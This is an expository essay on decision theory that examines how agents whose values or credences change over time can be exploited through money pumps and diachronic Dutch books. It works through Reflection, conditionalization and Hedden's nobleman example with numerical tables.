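# Exploitability of Agents Whose Choices Change Their Own Values

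## Values, plans and sure loss

An agent whose values change can make a series of choices that each look good at the time but leave it worse off than it needed to be, by both its old values and its new ones. Philosophers and economists call such an agent exploitable, because a trader who offered it those choices could profit from them. The problem belongs to decision theory, the study of how to choose given one's beliefs and desires. The problem is hardest when the agent's own actions change its values, as when someone takes a job, has a child or joins a movement knowing that it will change what they care about.

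Strohmaier and Messerli point out in *Preference Change* (2023) that for most of its history, decision theory dealt with agents whose preferences don't change. Economists began to study changing preferences in the 1950s, when Robert Strotz asked whether a person will follow a consumption plan they are free to reconsider. A large literature on choice over time has developed since. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes its common problem as a series of choices that serves a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well. Changing values are one of several causes of this problem.

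### Preferences, utilities and trees

A utility function assigns higher numbers to the things an agent prefers. Suppose an agent has room for only one work of art. Today it values a certain painting at 10 and a certain sculpture at 4, but tomorrow it will value the painting at 4 and the sculpture at 10. Each unit of money adds 1 to its total utility on both days. The agent would therefore pay up to 6 today to have the painting instead of the sculpture, and up to 6 tomorrow to have the sculpture instead of the painting.

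When the outcome is uncertain, the agent uses expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility times its probability. A raffle ticket that wins the painting with probability 0.6 and the sculpture with probability 0.4 is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 today. Tomorrow the same ticket is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4, even though the odds and the agent's beliefs about them are the same, because its utilities for the two prizes have swapped.

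A decision tree shows an agent's choices in order. Squares usually mark points where the agent chooses, and circles mark points where chance decides or the agent learns something. Every path through the tree ends in an outcome. An ordinary tree uses one utility function throughout. To represent a foreseen change of values, Spohn, in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, describes trees in which every choice point has its own probabilities and utilities, almost as if a different agent were choosing there.

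Suppose the agent owns the sculpture and a dealer plans two offers. Today the dealer will offer the painting for the sculpture plus 3. If the agent accepts, the dealer will return tomorrow and offer the sculpture back for the painting plus another 3. If the agent refuses today, the dealer will not return. The tree has three endings.

| What the agent does | What it ends with | Worth by today's values | Worth by tomorrow's values |
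|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses today | Sculpture | 4 | 10 |
| Accepts today, refuses tomorrow | Painting, less 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Accepts both offers | Sculpture, less 6 | −2 | 4 |

An agent that takes the offers one at a time accepts both. Today it compares 7 with 4, and tomorrow it compares 4 with 1. It finishes with the sculpture it started with and 6 less in cash.

Backward induction means working from the end of the tree to the beginning. If the agent has the painting tomorrow, it will accept the second offer, because 4 is greater than 1 by the values it will then have. It therefore won't keep the painting, even if it intends to today. This leaves a choice between the top row and the bottom row, and by today's values the agent prefers 4 to −2, so it sends the dealer away. Foresight protects the agent in this tree, but may not in others that a dealer could build.

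The dealer's two offers form a money pump, a series of trades in which an agent pays for something it could have kept or had for free. Most money pumps in the literature involve no change of values. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with a professor who prefers contract A to contract B, B to C, and C to A. A dean charges $20 for each exchange and leads the professor from A to C to B and back to A, gaining $60. Gustafsson holds preferences constant throughout every decision tree because he wants to show that the fault lies in the cycle itself. The sculpture's owner has no cyclic preferences on either day, so any loss comes from the change in its preferences between the two days.

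### What counts as a change of values

If the agent learns overnight that the painting is a copy, it will pay less for it tomorrow, but its desire for an original hasn't changed. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of a person who is indifferent between two lottery tickets until they learn which one has won. They call the preference for the winning ticket derived and the underlying preference for winning fundamental. Spohn draws much the same distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic preferences. Changes in derived preferences are easy to model in expected utility theory, because the probabilities change while the utilities of the final outcomes stay the same.

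A value change, by contrast, is a change in what the agent wants for its own sake. The sculpture's owner knows everything about both works on both days, but comes to care more for one than the other.

News can also cause a value change, which is then easy to confuse with a preference change that the news justifies. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine an outgoing person who receives a letter about the death of a loved one and afterwards no longer wants company. The letter causes the change but contains no reason to think less of parties. The two kinds of change differ in whether the information justifies the new preference in light of deeper preferences the person already had, since information can come before either kind.

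Some economists have doubted that fundamental preferences ever change. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences for some underlying good can explain apparent changes of taste. On their account, the heroin addict wants euphoria throughout, and heroin use changes how hard it is to produce. The follower of fashion always wants social distinction, but the clothes that confer it change. Strohmaier and Messerli accept that such models can be built but deny that they are always better. Heroin acts on the nervous system, where preferences reside, so it would be surprising if it left all the fundamental ones unchanged. The hidden goods that a stable-taste model needs can also be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. This seems right, although it also means that a model-builder can nearly always redescribe a value change as something else by making the model more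 complex.

An agent may also have had a settled taste all along without knowing what it was. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig) studies people who must learn their tastes by trying things. Such people reverse their choices along the way, and because each trial means giving up the chance to have something else, they may never learn some of their tastes. An artificial agent that is unsure which reward function is correct is in a similar position.

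An agent that is only learning about its values cannot expect its estimate of them to move in a known direction, because that estimate already averages over everything it might find out. Value change need not follow this rule. Today the painting leads the sculpture by 6. If the agent is only learning about its taste, the painting's lead tomorrow must also average 6. If it thinks the sculpture has a 0.8 probability of leading by 6 tomorrow, the painting must lead by 54 in the remaining cases, since 0.2 × 54 − 0.8 × 6 = 6. If the agent is certain that the sculpture will lead tomorrow, the average cannot be 6, so learning cannot be the explanation.

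An observer sees an agent's choices but not the numbers behind them, so reversals are weak evidence of changed values. In an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, about half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about a fifth did when the experimenters let them choose again on the day. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show how people with steady standards could behave like this. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that they will feel gorged on the day and prefer the healthy snack by 5, and an 80 percent chance that they will prefer the unhealthy one by 1. In advance, the healthy snack is ahead by 0.2 on average, so they choose it, and four times out of five they later switch. Strack and Taubinsky prove that when options lie along a line and liking falls away on either side of a favourite, the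 only pattern that rules out this explanation is a pair of options whose order reverses with probability one. Such patterns are rare in real data. The example of the painting and the sculpture is artificial in this respect, because the agent knows for certain that its ranking will flip.

### What the agent can do about the change

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) sorts a range of cases by whether a person's values change through their own decision, outside events, or ordinary drift over time. When studying exploitation, it is more useful to know how much control the agent has over the change.

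Sometimes an agent's choice has no effect on whether its values change. The owner of the sculpture will wake up with new tastes whatever it does tonight. Pettigrew's Fernando would now like to give his money to charity, but he expects that once he has retired he will want to keep it for his children. He can sign a binding pledge today or decline, but his priorities will shift either way.

In other cases the agent can avoid the change. If its taste will switch only if it attends a sculptor's evening class, it can stay at home and keep loving the painting. Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's characters, is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that the finished book would not meet them. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay as they are, and she will know that the book would have met them.

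In other cases, the agent may be able to choose how its values change. For example, it might have to pick between the sculptor's class and a painter's, each of which would deepen a different love. *Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist 2006) discusses a less comfortable example, in which someone knows that they will prefer to be single if they marry and prefer to be married if they stay single.

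A value change is choice-dependent when the agent's action causes, prevents or steers it. Such changes make plans harder to compare because different plans can leave the agent with different values, whereas a change that happens regardless leaves it with the same later values whatever it does. For example, an agent might either skip a class and keep a painting it values at 10, or attend the class, which changes its values, and take a sculpture it then values at 10. The two 10s come from different utility functions, so it takes a further argument to show that the two satisfactions are equally good.

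### When a loss is exploitation

One can avoid that argument by setting a strict standard for exploitability. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, define a dominated sequence of choices as one that yields a worse outcome, whatever happens, than another sequence the agent could have chosen. They assume that the agent's preferences over outcomes do not change, so they need not specify which preferences make an outcome worse. For an agent whose values change, "worse" has to mean worse by all the values the agent has or may come to have. Accepting both of the dealer's offers meets this standard, because it is worse than refusing by 6 on today's values (−2 against 4) and by 6 on tomorrow's (4 against 10).

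A sure loss is a loss that the agent suffers however the world turns out. Buying a losing raffle ticket is not a sure loss, because the ticket could have won. In this literature, sure losses and dominated sequences of choices usually occur together, but each can occur without the other. A householder with a burst pipe faces a sure loss but may still be making the best available choice, if every alternative costs more. And someone who makes a profit of 1 has chosen a dominated sequence if another available sequence was certain to bring 2.

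The verdict on the dealer's offers depends on the agent wanting more money on both days. A shared currency is anything that keeps its worth to the agent through the change, and it need not be money. Gustafsson's arguments use a "souring", a version of a prospect that is certainly worse in some respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. Lost time or damaged health would serve as well as lost money. But the case for exploitation requires some shared currency. If the agent were going to take a vow of poverty overnight and wish to be rid of its money, then by tomorrow's values the sculpture less 6 would be better than the sculpture alone, and the case would fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related concession that inconsistent choices over time may be inevitable for someone so transformed that they have no continuing concerns.

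For the same reason, a loss by the agent's old values alone does not amount to exploitation. Suppose the agent starts with the painting and tomorrow, after its taste has switched, pays the dealer 3 to exchange it for the sculpture. The agent falls from 10 to 1 by today's values but rises from 4 to 7 by tomorrow's. Keeping the painting would have been better by one standard and worse by the other, so the exchange is not dominated, and the agent has paid for something it wanted. Now suppose the agent could have had the sculpture for free at the outset. Taking it then and keeping it would have been worth 4 by today's values and 10 by tomorrow's, against 1 and 7 for the route the agent took, so the same payment of 3 completes a dominated sequence. The dealer's profit is therefore not enough to show exploitation, which also depends on what other options the agent had.

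Regret does not establish a sure loss either. Bykvist's reluctant spouse will wish they had chosen otherwise whether they marry or stay single, because each choice would give them values that favour the other. But neither choice is worse by both sets of values.

For a sure loss to count against an agent, the exploiter must also know no more than the agent does. A dealer who knows that a painting is a forgery can take money from even a perfectly rational buyer, and so can a dealer who knows that the buyer's tastes are about to change when the buyer doesn't. These losses come from the buyer's lack of information, not from a flaw in how the buyer values things or plans. Rabinowicz (2006), in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments*, therefore describes a clever bookie who knows no more than the agent does. Gustafsson also requires the agent to know in advance the whole series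 of offers it will face. Some textbook cases are weak by this standard. In the encyclopedia's example, Alex trades in a circle through three types of computer at a dollar a trade and is left with $97 of his $100, but each offer takes him by surprise. A sure loss counts against an agent whose values change only if the agent foresees both the offers and the change in its values, and trades anyway.

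Whether the agent goes ahead depends partly on how it plans. It might judge each offer as though no other would follow, assume it will carry out the plan it now thinks best, predict its later choices and work around them, or stick to a plan even after it no longer wants to. The question is therefore which changes of value, combined with which ways of choosing, produce a dominated sequence.

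## Dutch books over time and expected changes of belief

The argument that a change of values can make an agent exploitable follows an older argument about changes of belief. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certain that something is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). An agent with a credence of 0.1 in a proposition H will pay up to 0.10 for a bet that pays 1 if H is true, and up to 0.90 for a bet that pays 1 if H is false. Suppose its credence in H is 0.1 today and it knows that it will be 0.9 tomorrow. Today it pays a bookie 0.90 for a bet that pays 1 if H is false, and tomorrow it pays him 0.90 for a bet that pays 1 if H is true. Exactly one of these bets will win, so the agent pays 1.80, collects 1 and loses 0.80 whether or not H is true.

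A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. In the original version, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, the bookie offers all the bets at once. *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) gives the example of an agent with a credence of 0.75 in heads and 0.75 in tails on the same toss. The agent will pay 1.50 in total for two tickets that together are certain to return exactly 1. Its credences conflict at a single moment because they add up to more than 1. In a diachronic Dutch book, the bookie spreads the bets over time, and the agent's credences may be consistent with one another on each day.

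A loss on bets made at different times doesn't always reveal a fault. *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* (Gallow, 2019) describes a rational agent who pays 0.60 for a bet on some proposition, then receives evidence that lowers its credence from 0.6 to 0.4, and pays another 0.60 for a bet against the same proposition. It has now paid 1.20 for a guaranteed return of 1. But the evidence might have raised its credence instead, and then it would not have bought the second bet. For a diachronic Dutch book, the bookie must be able to settle on a strategy beforehand while knowing no more than the agent. The bookie in the first example can do this because he and the agent both know today what the agent will believe tomorrow.

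### When the shift is only possible

Agents are seldom certain how their credences will change. Suppose instead that the agent's credence in H has an even chance of jumping from 0.1 to 0.9, and that the agent doesn't regard the jump as evidence about H. Its current credence in H conditional on the jump is then also 0.1. This time the bookie starts by selling the agent a conditional bet that costs 0.90 and pays 1 if H is false, but refunds the price if the jump doesn't happen. If the jump happens, the bookie then sells the agent a bet on H for 0.90, and the agent loses 0.80 overall, as before. If it doesn't, the agent breaks even, so the loss is not yet sure.

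A side bet on the jump closes the gap. The agent wins 0.40 if the jump happens and loses 0.40 if it doesn't, which is fair when the jump has a 50% chance of happening.

| What happens | Today's conditional bet against H | Today's side bet on the jump | Tomorrow's bet on H | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump, H true | −0.90 | +0.40 | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| Jump, H false | +0.10 | +0.40 | −0.90 | −0.40 |
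| No jump | 0 | −0.40 | no bet | −0.40 |

*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) sets out the bets for any shift. Let d be today's probability that the agent's credence in H will become r, and let n be its credence in H today given that this happens. When r is greater than n, the agent loses r − n on the first and last bets together if the shift happens and nothing if it doesn't. It wins (1 − d)(r − n) on the side bet if the shift happens and loses d(r − n) if it doesn't, so its total loss is d(r − n) either way. When r is smaller than n, the bookie reverses every bet. He can therefore profit whenever r and n differ and the shift has some chance of happening.

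### Reflection and conditionalization

In 1984 Bas van Fraassen used this argument to conclude that r and n should never differ. His principle, which he called Reflection, requires that if an agent supposes it will later have a credence of r in some proposition, its current credence in that proposition, given that supposition, should also be r. Today's credence must therefore equal the average of the credences the agent might have tomorrow, weighted by their probabilities. If an agent's credence in rain is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.2 tomorrow, it should be 0.4 today. An agent that is only learning about its own tastes obeys the same rule.

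Van Fraassen's argument closely resembles an earlier one by David Lewis, which Paul Teller published in 1973. Lewis was defending conditionalization, the rule that an agent who learns E and nothing else should adopt the credences it previously had on the supposition of E. Suppose a patient has a credence of 0.3 in having an illness on the supposition that a test comes back positive, but plans to move to 0.8 if it does. A positive result has a probability of 0.5. Before the test, the bookie sells the patient a bet for 0.70 that pays 1 if the patient does not have the illness, and he will refund the price if the result is negative. After a positive result, he sells the patient a bet for 0.80 that pays 1 if the patient has the illness. The patient has then paid 1.50 for two bets that together return exactly 1. By adding a side bet on the test result, the bookie can make the patient lose 0.25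 whether the result is positive or negative.

The bookie's last bet depends on a test result in Lewis's argument and on the agent's own state of mind in van Fraassen's. Several attempts to accept one argument and reject the other rely on this difference.

Lewis's argument works only if the bookie knows before the test how the patient will respond to the result. He can't construct a Dutch book against a patient who has no plan and reacts in whatever way seems right at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* therefore treats the argument as an objection only to committing in advance to a rule other than conditionalization.

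Lewis also assumed that the possible pieces of evidence are mutually exclusive and that the agent will learn exactly one of them. Gallow describes a case where this assumption fails. An agent is about to enter a room containing a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere, and gives each a credence of 1/3. A truthful friend tells it that it will learn either that the object is green or that the object is a sphere. Each would rule out one possibility, but neither would rule out the green sphere. An agent that conditionalizes will therefore raise its credence in the green sphere from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever it learns. It will pay 2/3 for a bet against the green sphere beforehand and 1/2 for a bet on it afterwards, so it is certain to lose 1/6. The agent can't avoid this problem by raising its credence to 1/2 in advance, because it would then expect to reach 2/3. If it moved to 2/3, it would expect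 to reach 4/5, and so on towards certainty.

One could reply that an agent who learns that the object is green also learns that this is what it has learned. "I learned that it is green" and "I learned that it is a sphere" exclude each other, so Lewis's assumption would hold. Gallow's case needs an agent that can learn something without learning that it has done so. If such agents are possible, whether a bookie can exploit an agent depends partly on what the agent might have learned instead, but conditionalization takes account only of the agent's earlier credences and what it did learn. Gallow concludes that nobody can accept both conditionalization as a rule for every case and Lewis's premise that ideally rational agents never fall to a diachronic Dutch book.

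### Foreseen distortion

Most philosophers reject Reflection because it implies that people who expect their judgement to fail should hold absurd beliefs. In David Christensen's 1991 example, a drug called LSQ makes people 99 percent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Reflection requires someone who is certain that they are about to take LSQ to be 99 percent confident already that they can fly.

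Briggs collects six kinds of counterexample, and some are much less exotic. A person eating spaghetti expects to forget the meal. They will later put the chance that they ate spaghetti at 0.1, because they have it one night in ten, but this is no reason to doubt now that they are eating it. An agnostic is considering a doctorate at a university where all the professors believe that people can choose their beliefs, and expects to believe in God by the end of it, but enrolling there is not evidence that God exists. This case comes closest to a change of values, because the student's standards change.

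Christensen concluded that a diachronic Dutch book need not reveal irrationality. If one person has a credence of 0.1 in H and another has a credence of 0.9, a bookie can sell each of them a bet for 0.90 and pay out only 1 in total, but their disagreement doesn't show that either is irrational. Christensen thought the same was true of one person's credences at different times. Briggs replies that people couldn't reason or plan if their earlier and later selves cohered no better than two strangers. Christensen's comparison would also excuse the patient who plans to overreact to the test. And unlike either stranger, an agent that foresees its own shift knows that it will bear the combined loss from both bets, which gives it a reason to do something about it now.

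### Refusing the first bet

Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, argues that an agent who looks ahead will do something about them. His example is a driver who is certain, while sober, that they could not drive safely after ten drinks. The driver also knows that after ten drinks they would be certain that they could. There is an even chance that they will drink this much tonight. The bookie first offers a bet with these terms:

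- If the driver gets drunk and can't drive safely, they win 2.
- If the driver gets drunk and can drive safely, they lose 2.
- If the driver doesn't get drunk, they lose 1.

This is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 by the driver's present credences. If the driver gets drunk, the bookie offers a second bet, which wins 1 if they can drive safely and loses 3 if they can't. The drunk driver accepts it and loses 1 overall whether or not they can drive safely. A driver who stays sober also loses 1.

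The driver can avoid the loss by using backward induction. They know that they will accept the second bet if they get drunk, so taking the first bet means losing 1 for certain, while refusing it costs nothing. Maher compares the second bet to a tax on winnings, which can make a bet at good odds not worth taking. The driver violates Reflection but isn't willing to accept a sure loss.

The driver may not be sure that the bookie will make the second offer. The first bet is then worth taking if the chance of a second offer, should the driver get drunk, is below one in three. A driver who takes it may lose, but Maher points out that risking a loss for a gain is not irrational. He also rejects the claim that rational people never expect to make choices they now think are bad, since they may expect to be under the influence of a drug, perhaps against their will. The claim also amounts to Reflection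 itself, so it can't be used to prove Reflection.

Maher thinks that Lewis's argument fails for the same reason as van Fraassen's. But his solution assumes that the driver can avoid the second bet by refusing the first, and a bookie who will offer the second bet regardless is harder to deal with. Briggs finds Brian Skyrms's 1993 reply to Maher compelling. Even when refusing works, the driver gives up a bet worth 0.5 to them, which they would take if they could trust themselves to turn down the second.

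Van Fraassen also defended Reflection without a Dutch book argument. He argued that judging something probable is a kind of commitment, and that people of integrity stand behind their commitments, including future ones. Someone who said "I might promise to marry you and then not do it" would undermine their own promise. Maher thinks this is the wrong comparison, because the driver doesn't expect to act against the credences they will have when drunk. The driver is more like someone who says that they would be making a foolish choice if they ever decided to marry. Most of the critics' examples resembled Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgement when he heard the sirens. Van Fraassen (1995) answered these critics with a further argument that did not rely on Dutch books.

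### Can one argument survive without the other?

Many philosophers would like to keep Lewis's argument and reject van Fraassen's, even though the bets are almost the same. Briggs tries to do this by distinguishing incoherence from self-doubt. Someone who believes both A and not-A is incoherent, because their beliefs can't both be true, but someone who believes that they have contradictory beliefs is only doubting themselves, and may have good evidence for it. To tell the two apart, Briggs takes the bets that the agent's actual credences support and asks how the same bets would turn out in other possible situations, including ones where the agent's credences are different. The agent is incoherent only if the bets lose in all of them.

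The agent with an even chance of a jump from 0.1 to 0.9 makes only today's two bets if the jump doesn't happen. Those bets would win 0.10 and 0.40 in a possible situation where the jump does happen and H is false. They don't lose in every situation, so the agent is only doubting itself. For the patient, Briggs adopts Lewis's assumption that agents can't be mistaken about their evidence, so if the test is negative, only situations where it is negative count. The patient loses 0.25 in all of them and is therefore incoherent.

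Mahtani (2012), in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, objects that this test for coherence is too strict. Suppose the person eating spaghetti thinks they might forget the meal, and knows that they will be aware of their later credence, perhaps because someone will offer them a bet on it. That credence is now part of their evidence. Under the assumption Briggs used for the patient, only situations where the credence has its actual value count, and the bets lose in all of them. The person now counts as incoherent under the test, although the only difference is that they know their own mind better.

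Briggs accepted this consequence in correspondence with Mahtani, arguing that a coherent agent must be certain that it will conditionalize. Mahtani answers with an example in which a chess master tells a spectator that one of the players can checkmate the other in two moves. The spectator quickly works out which player it is, but isn't quite certain of having reasoned correctly. Calling this person incoherent seems too strict. Mahtani concludes that we cannot accept one argument without the other, and that we should reject both.

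In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani proposes a different test: an agent is incoherent only if its bets would lose under every interpretation of the sentences it bets on. Van Fraassen's argument fails this test, and whether Lewis's passes remains open. Rescorla (2023), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, replies that people bet on what a sentence means, so it is irrelevant what would happen if the sentence meant something else.

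Rescorla separates the arguments by what the bookie has to know. To be sure of a profit from an agent that violates Reflection, the bookie must find out whether its credence has jumped. If he wrongly thinks it hasn't, he won't offer the second bet, and the agent in the table will gain 0.50 when H is false. With the patient, he only needs the test result. Rescorla argues that if bookies can misjudge people's credences, an agent that conditionalizes faces no sure loss even if it violates Reflection, while an agent that follows any other rule still does.

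Zollman and Dorst's work suggests that this defence helps only some agents. They imagine an agent that will become certain of heads if a coin lands heads, but will keep a credence of 0.5 if it lands tails. Its credence in heads is 0.5 today, but its expected credence tomorrow is 0.75, so it violates Reflection. If it remembered this arrangement and knew its own credence, it could infer from its uncertainty that the coin had landed tails. An agent that stays uncertain must therefore have lost confidence in the arrangement or not know its own credence.

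Zollman and Dorst call the first agent unstable, and find that a bookie can exploit it in all three versions of the betting set-up they examine. The second agent is safe if the bookie must fix his bets and prices in advance. In the other two versions it either corrects itself or loses money, provided it is known to act reliably on its credences. Someone who foresees the effects of LSQ and will know perfectly well that they believe they can fly is closer to the unstable agent. Imperfect self-knowledge doesn't remove their problem.

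### Learning and damage

A diachronic Dutch book exploits a mismatch between an agent's later credence and the credence it now thinks that later opinion would justify. We can't tell from the bookie's profit which of the two is at fault. In the first example, the agent is certain that its credence in H will rise from 0.1 to 0.9, and the bookie makes 0.80 whatever causes the rise. If the agent expects the rise to come from good evidence, it should raise its credence to 0.9 today. If it expects the rise to come from a drug, it should stay at 0.1 and try to protect itself from tomorrow's bets.

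Maher proposes that regarding a shift in belief as learning means satisfying Reflection for that shift. The cause doesn't matter. A drug that made someone certain how a coin would land wouldn't normally teach them anything, but it would if they thought a benevolent genie would make the coin match their belief. Testimony normally teaches people things, but not when they think the speaker is persuasive but ignorant. Someone can also learn without new evidence, for example by working out the square root of 289.

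According to Briggs, an agent should obey Reflection if it is certain that it will conditionalize and that the evidence it conditionalizes on will be true. This follows from the laws of probability, given idealizing assumptions, including perfect knowledge of one's own credences. Few people can be certain of either condition, so Briggs also gives a rule for everyone else. Supposing that its later credence will be r, the agent's credence now should be r − D, where D is the amount by which it expects r to exceed what the evidence supports. When D is 0, the rule is Reflection. For someone sure that the drug LSQ has no bearing on whether they can fly, D cancels the drug's whole effect.

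Many shifts are partly learning and partly damage. Maher imagines a magician called Persi, who you think is 90 percent likely to know how a coin has landed. Persi is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he tells you. Briggs calculates that if Persi says heads, there is a 90 percent chance that he knows and a further 5 percent chance that he has guessed correctly, so his word justifies a credence of 0.95. If you started at 0.5, the rise to 0.95 is learning and the further rise to 1 is damage.

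An agent can often choose whether to undergo a shift, and Maher thinks Reflection's real connection to rationality lies in that choice. Suppose you can bet on a coin toss, winning $1 if you are right and losing $2 if you are wrong. If you think heads and tails are equally likely, you won't bet. A drug that makes you certain of heads or tails at random would lead you to bet anyway, at an expected loss of $0.50, so you should refuse it. Maher proves that, other things being equal, a shift that violates Reflection never has a higher expected utility than an alternative that satisfies it. The conditions include that you would learn just as much from the alternative and that the shift affects your prospects only through your later choices.

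When these conditions fail, accepting some damage can be rational. Talking to Persi will leave you overconfident, but if he is right nine times in ten, as Maher assumes, the bet you make afterwards has an expected gain of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70. If a superior being gave eternal bliss only to people who were certain that pigs can fly, it could be rational to take a drug that made you certain.

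In all these judgements, the agent compares a later credence with its current best estimate of the truth. The driver can call their drunken confidence a mistake because there is a fact about whether they can drive safely. If an agent will come to prefer a sculpture to a painting, there may be no such fact that would make the new preference mistaken, so a version of Reflection for values would need some other way to distinguish learning from damage.

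## Foreseen changes of value and dominated sequences of choices

Maher's driver loses money because drinking will make them misjudge how well they can drive. An agent whose values change can lose in much the same way, even if it is right about all the facts at every stage. The best-known example comes from Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which *Parfit and the Russians* quotes in a discussion of promising. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will automatically give the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent.

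Parfit's Russian does not end up with a dominated sequence. If the peasants get the land, the outcome is good by his youthful values and bad by his later ones, and if he keeps the land, the reverse is true. His sequence of choices can be worse than an alternative by both sets of values only if the older man also has a choice to make. Hedden (2012) adds such a choice in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*.

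### The nobleman's two donations

In Hedden's example, a 20-year-old nobleman is a fervent leftist who knows that by middle age he will be an equally fervent rightist. At 60 he will inherit $100,000. Today he can sign a binding contract to give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes. Whether or not he signs, he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes at 60. The law forbids larger gifts, and the effects of the two donations would cancel out.

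Hedden describes only the order of the nobleman's preferences, but the example is easier to follow with numbers that fit that order. Suppose each donation costs $50,000, and its effect is worth $80,000 to a supporter of the cause and −$80,000 to an opponent.

| What the nobleman does | Worth by the young man's values | Worth by the old man's values |
|---|---|---|
| Donates early only | 30 | −130 |
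| Donates neither time | 0 | 0 |
| Donates both times | −100 | −100 |
| Donates late only | −130 | 30 |

If the young man expects to make no donation at 60, signing gets him 30 instead of 0. If he expects to donate to the right, signing gets him −100 instead of −130, because the early donation cancels the political effect of the late one. He therefore signs in either case. At 60 he faces the same comparison with the political sides reversed, so he donates again. The two donations use up his whole inheritance and leave politics unchanged. By both sets of values, he is 100 worse off than if he had never donated.

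Backward induction saved the owner of the sculpture, who could send the dealer away and never see the second offer, but it doesn't save the nobleman. He correctly predicts that he will donate at 60, but he can't prevent the donation by refusing to sign, so the prediction only helps him choose −100 over −130.

Hedden credits Tom Dougherty with a similar repair to the money pump for cyclic preferences. In the usual version, an agent can escape by refusing the first trade, because the later trades depend on that one. In Dougherty's version, the agent starts with an apple pie, a blueberry pie and a cherry pie, and prefers apple to blueberry, blueberry to cherry and cherry to apple. Whatever it does, it will receive three offers, each letting it pay 10 cents to swap one pie for a kind it prefers. It accepts them all and ends up with the same three pies and 30 cents less.

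The nobleman funds two opposing political movements without anyone having to trick him, and the movements may never have heard of each other. But a printer who supplied leaflets to both could profit from him without knowing anything he doesn't.

### The two-step structure

Hedden calls a series of actions tragic if, at every time, the agent prefers some other series that it could have performed. He reduces his examples to a tree in which the agent goes up or down at one time and up or down again at a later time. The agent's preferences meet three conditions:

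- At the earlier time, it prefers going up, whatever it will do later.
- At the later time, it prefers going up, whatever it did earlier.
- At both times, it prefers going down twice to going up twice.

For the nobleman, going up means donating. Hedden points out that this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The two prisoners here are the nobleman at 20 and the nobleman at 60, who share the same money.

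The change can be less dramatic than a political conversion. Hedden counts time bias, the wish to have one's pains in the past and one's pleasures in the future, as a special case of a predictable shift in preferences. Most people have this bias to some degree. In Dougherty's example, a coin toss has decided which of two courses of surgery a patient will have. If it landed heads, the patient will have four hours of painful surgery on Tuesday and one hour on Thursday. If it landed tails, they will have none on Tuesday and three hours on Thursday. On Wednesday they will not remember whether they had surgery the day before. The patient cares only about future pain. They are also averse to risk, so they will accept slightly more pain on average to narrow the gap between the worst case and the best.

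On Monday the patient can take a pill that shortens Thursday's surgery by 29 minutes if the coin landed heads and lengthens it by 31 minutes if it landed tails. This adds a minute of pain on average but cuts the gap in total pain between heads and tails from two hours to one, so they take it. By Wednesday, they no longer care about any pain they had on Tuesday. Thursday will bring 31 minutes of pain after heads and 3 hours 31 minutes after tails, so tails is now worse. A second pill adds 30 minutes after heads and takes 30 minutes off after tails. The patient takes that too, and so is certain to have one more minute of pain on Thursday than if they had refused both pills.

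### What the loss requires

The nobleman's values at the two ages are exact opposites, but the loss can also arise when each self is merely indifferent to the other's cause. Donating both times is then worth 80 − 100 = −20 to each self, which is still worse than the 0 from never donating. The two donations together are no worse than none only if each self values the other's cause at 20 or more. The loss arises because each donation harms the other self more than it benefits the self that makes it. Someone who loses interest in old projects and takes up new ones can therefore waste money in the same way as someone who turns against the old ones.

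The loss also depends on the nobleman valuing money both before and after his values change. If he stopped caring about money before he was 60, he would then be indifferent between making both donations, which cancel out, and making neither. Donating twice would still be a waste by his youthful values but not by his later ones, so it would not be dominated.

Finally, the young man must be unable to control what he does at 60. If he could bind himself, he would sign the contract and rule out the later donation, an outcome worth 30 by his present values.

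The nobleman doesn't have to be certain that he will change. Suppose there is an even chance that he will still be a leftist at 60. Signing the contract is still better whatever happens, and it leads to 30 if he stays a leftist and −100 if he doesn't. A bookie can now add a side bet that pays the nobleman 65 if he changes and costs him 65 if he doesn't. The bet is fair, and it leaves him with −35 in both cases. He could have had 0 in both by refusing the bet and never donating. The bookie used the same method to turn a possible jump in credence into a sure loss.

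### When the nobleman can avoid the change

In the cases so far, the nobleman's politics will or may change whatever he does. Suppose instead that he will become a rightist only if he accepts a certain government post, which is otherwise worth nothing to him. If he refuses, he will remain a leftist, sign the contract and make no right-wing donation at 60, which is worth 30 by his present values. If he accepts, he will end up donating both times, which is worth −100 by the same values. He therefore needs a payment of more than 130 to accept the post. If his family has already arranged it for him, he will pay up to 130 to get out of it.

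This price is the sum of the 50 the right-wing donation would cost and the 80 of harm he now thinks it would do. None of it comes from a dislike of being a rightist. An agent with no preferences about its own values may still pay a lot to keep them, because of what it expects to do if they change. If the post had an even chance of converting him, he would pay up to 65.

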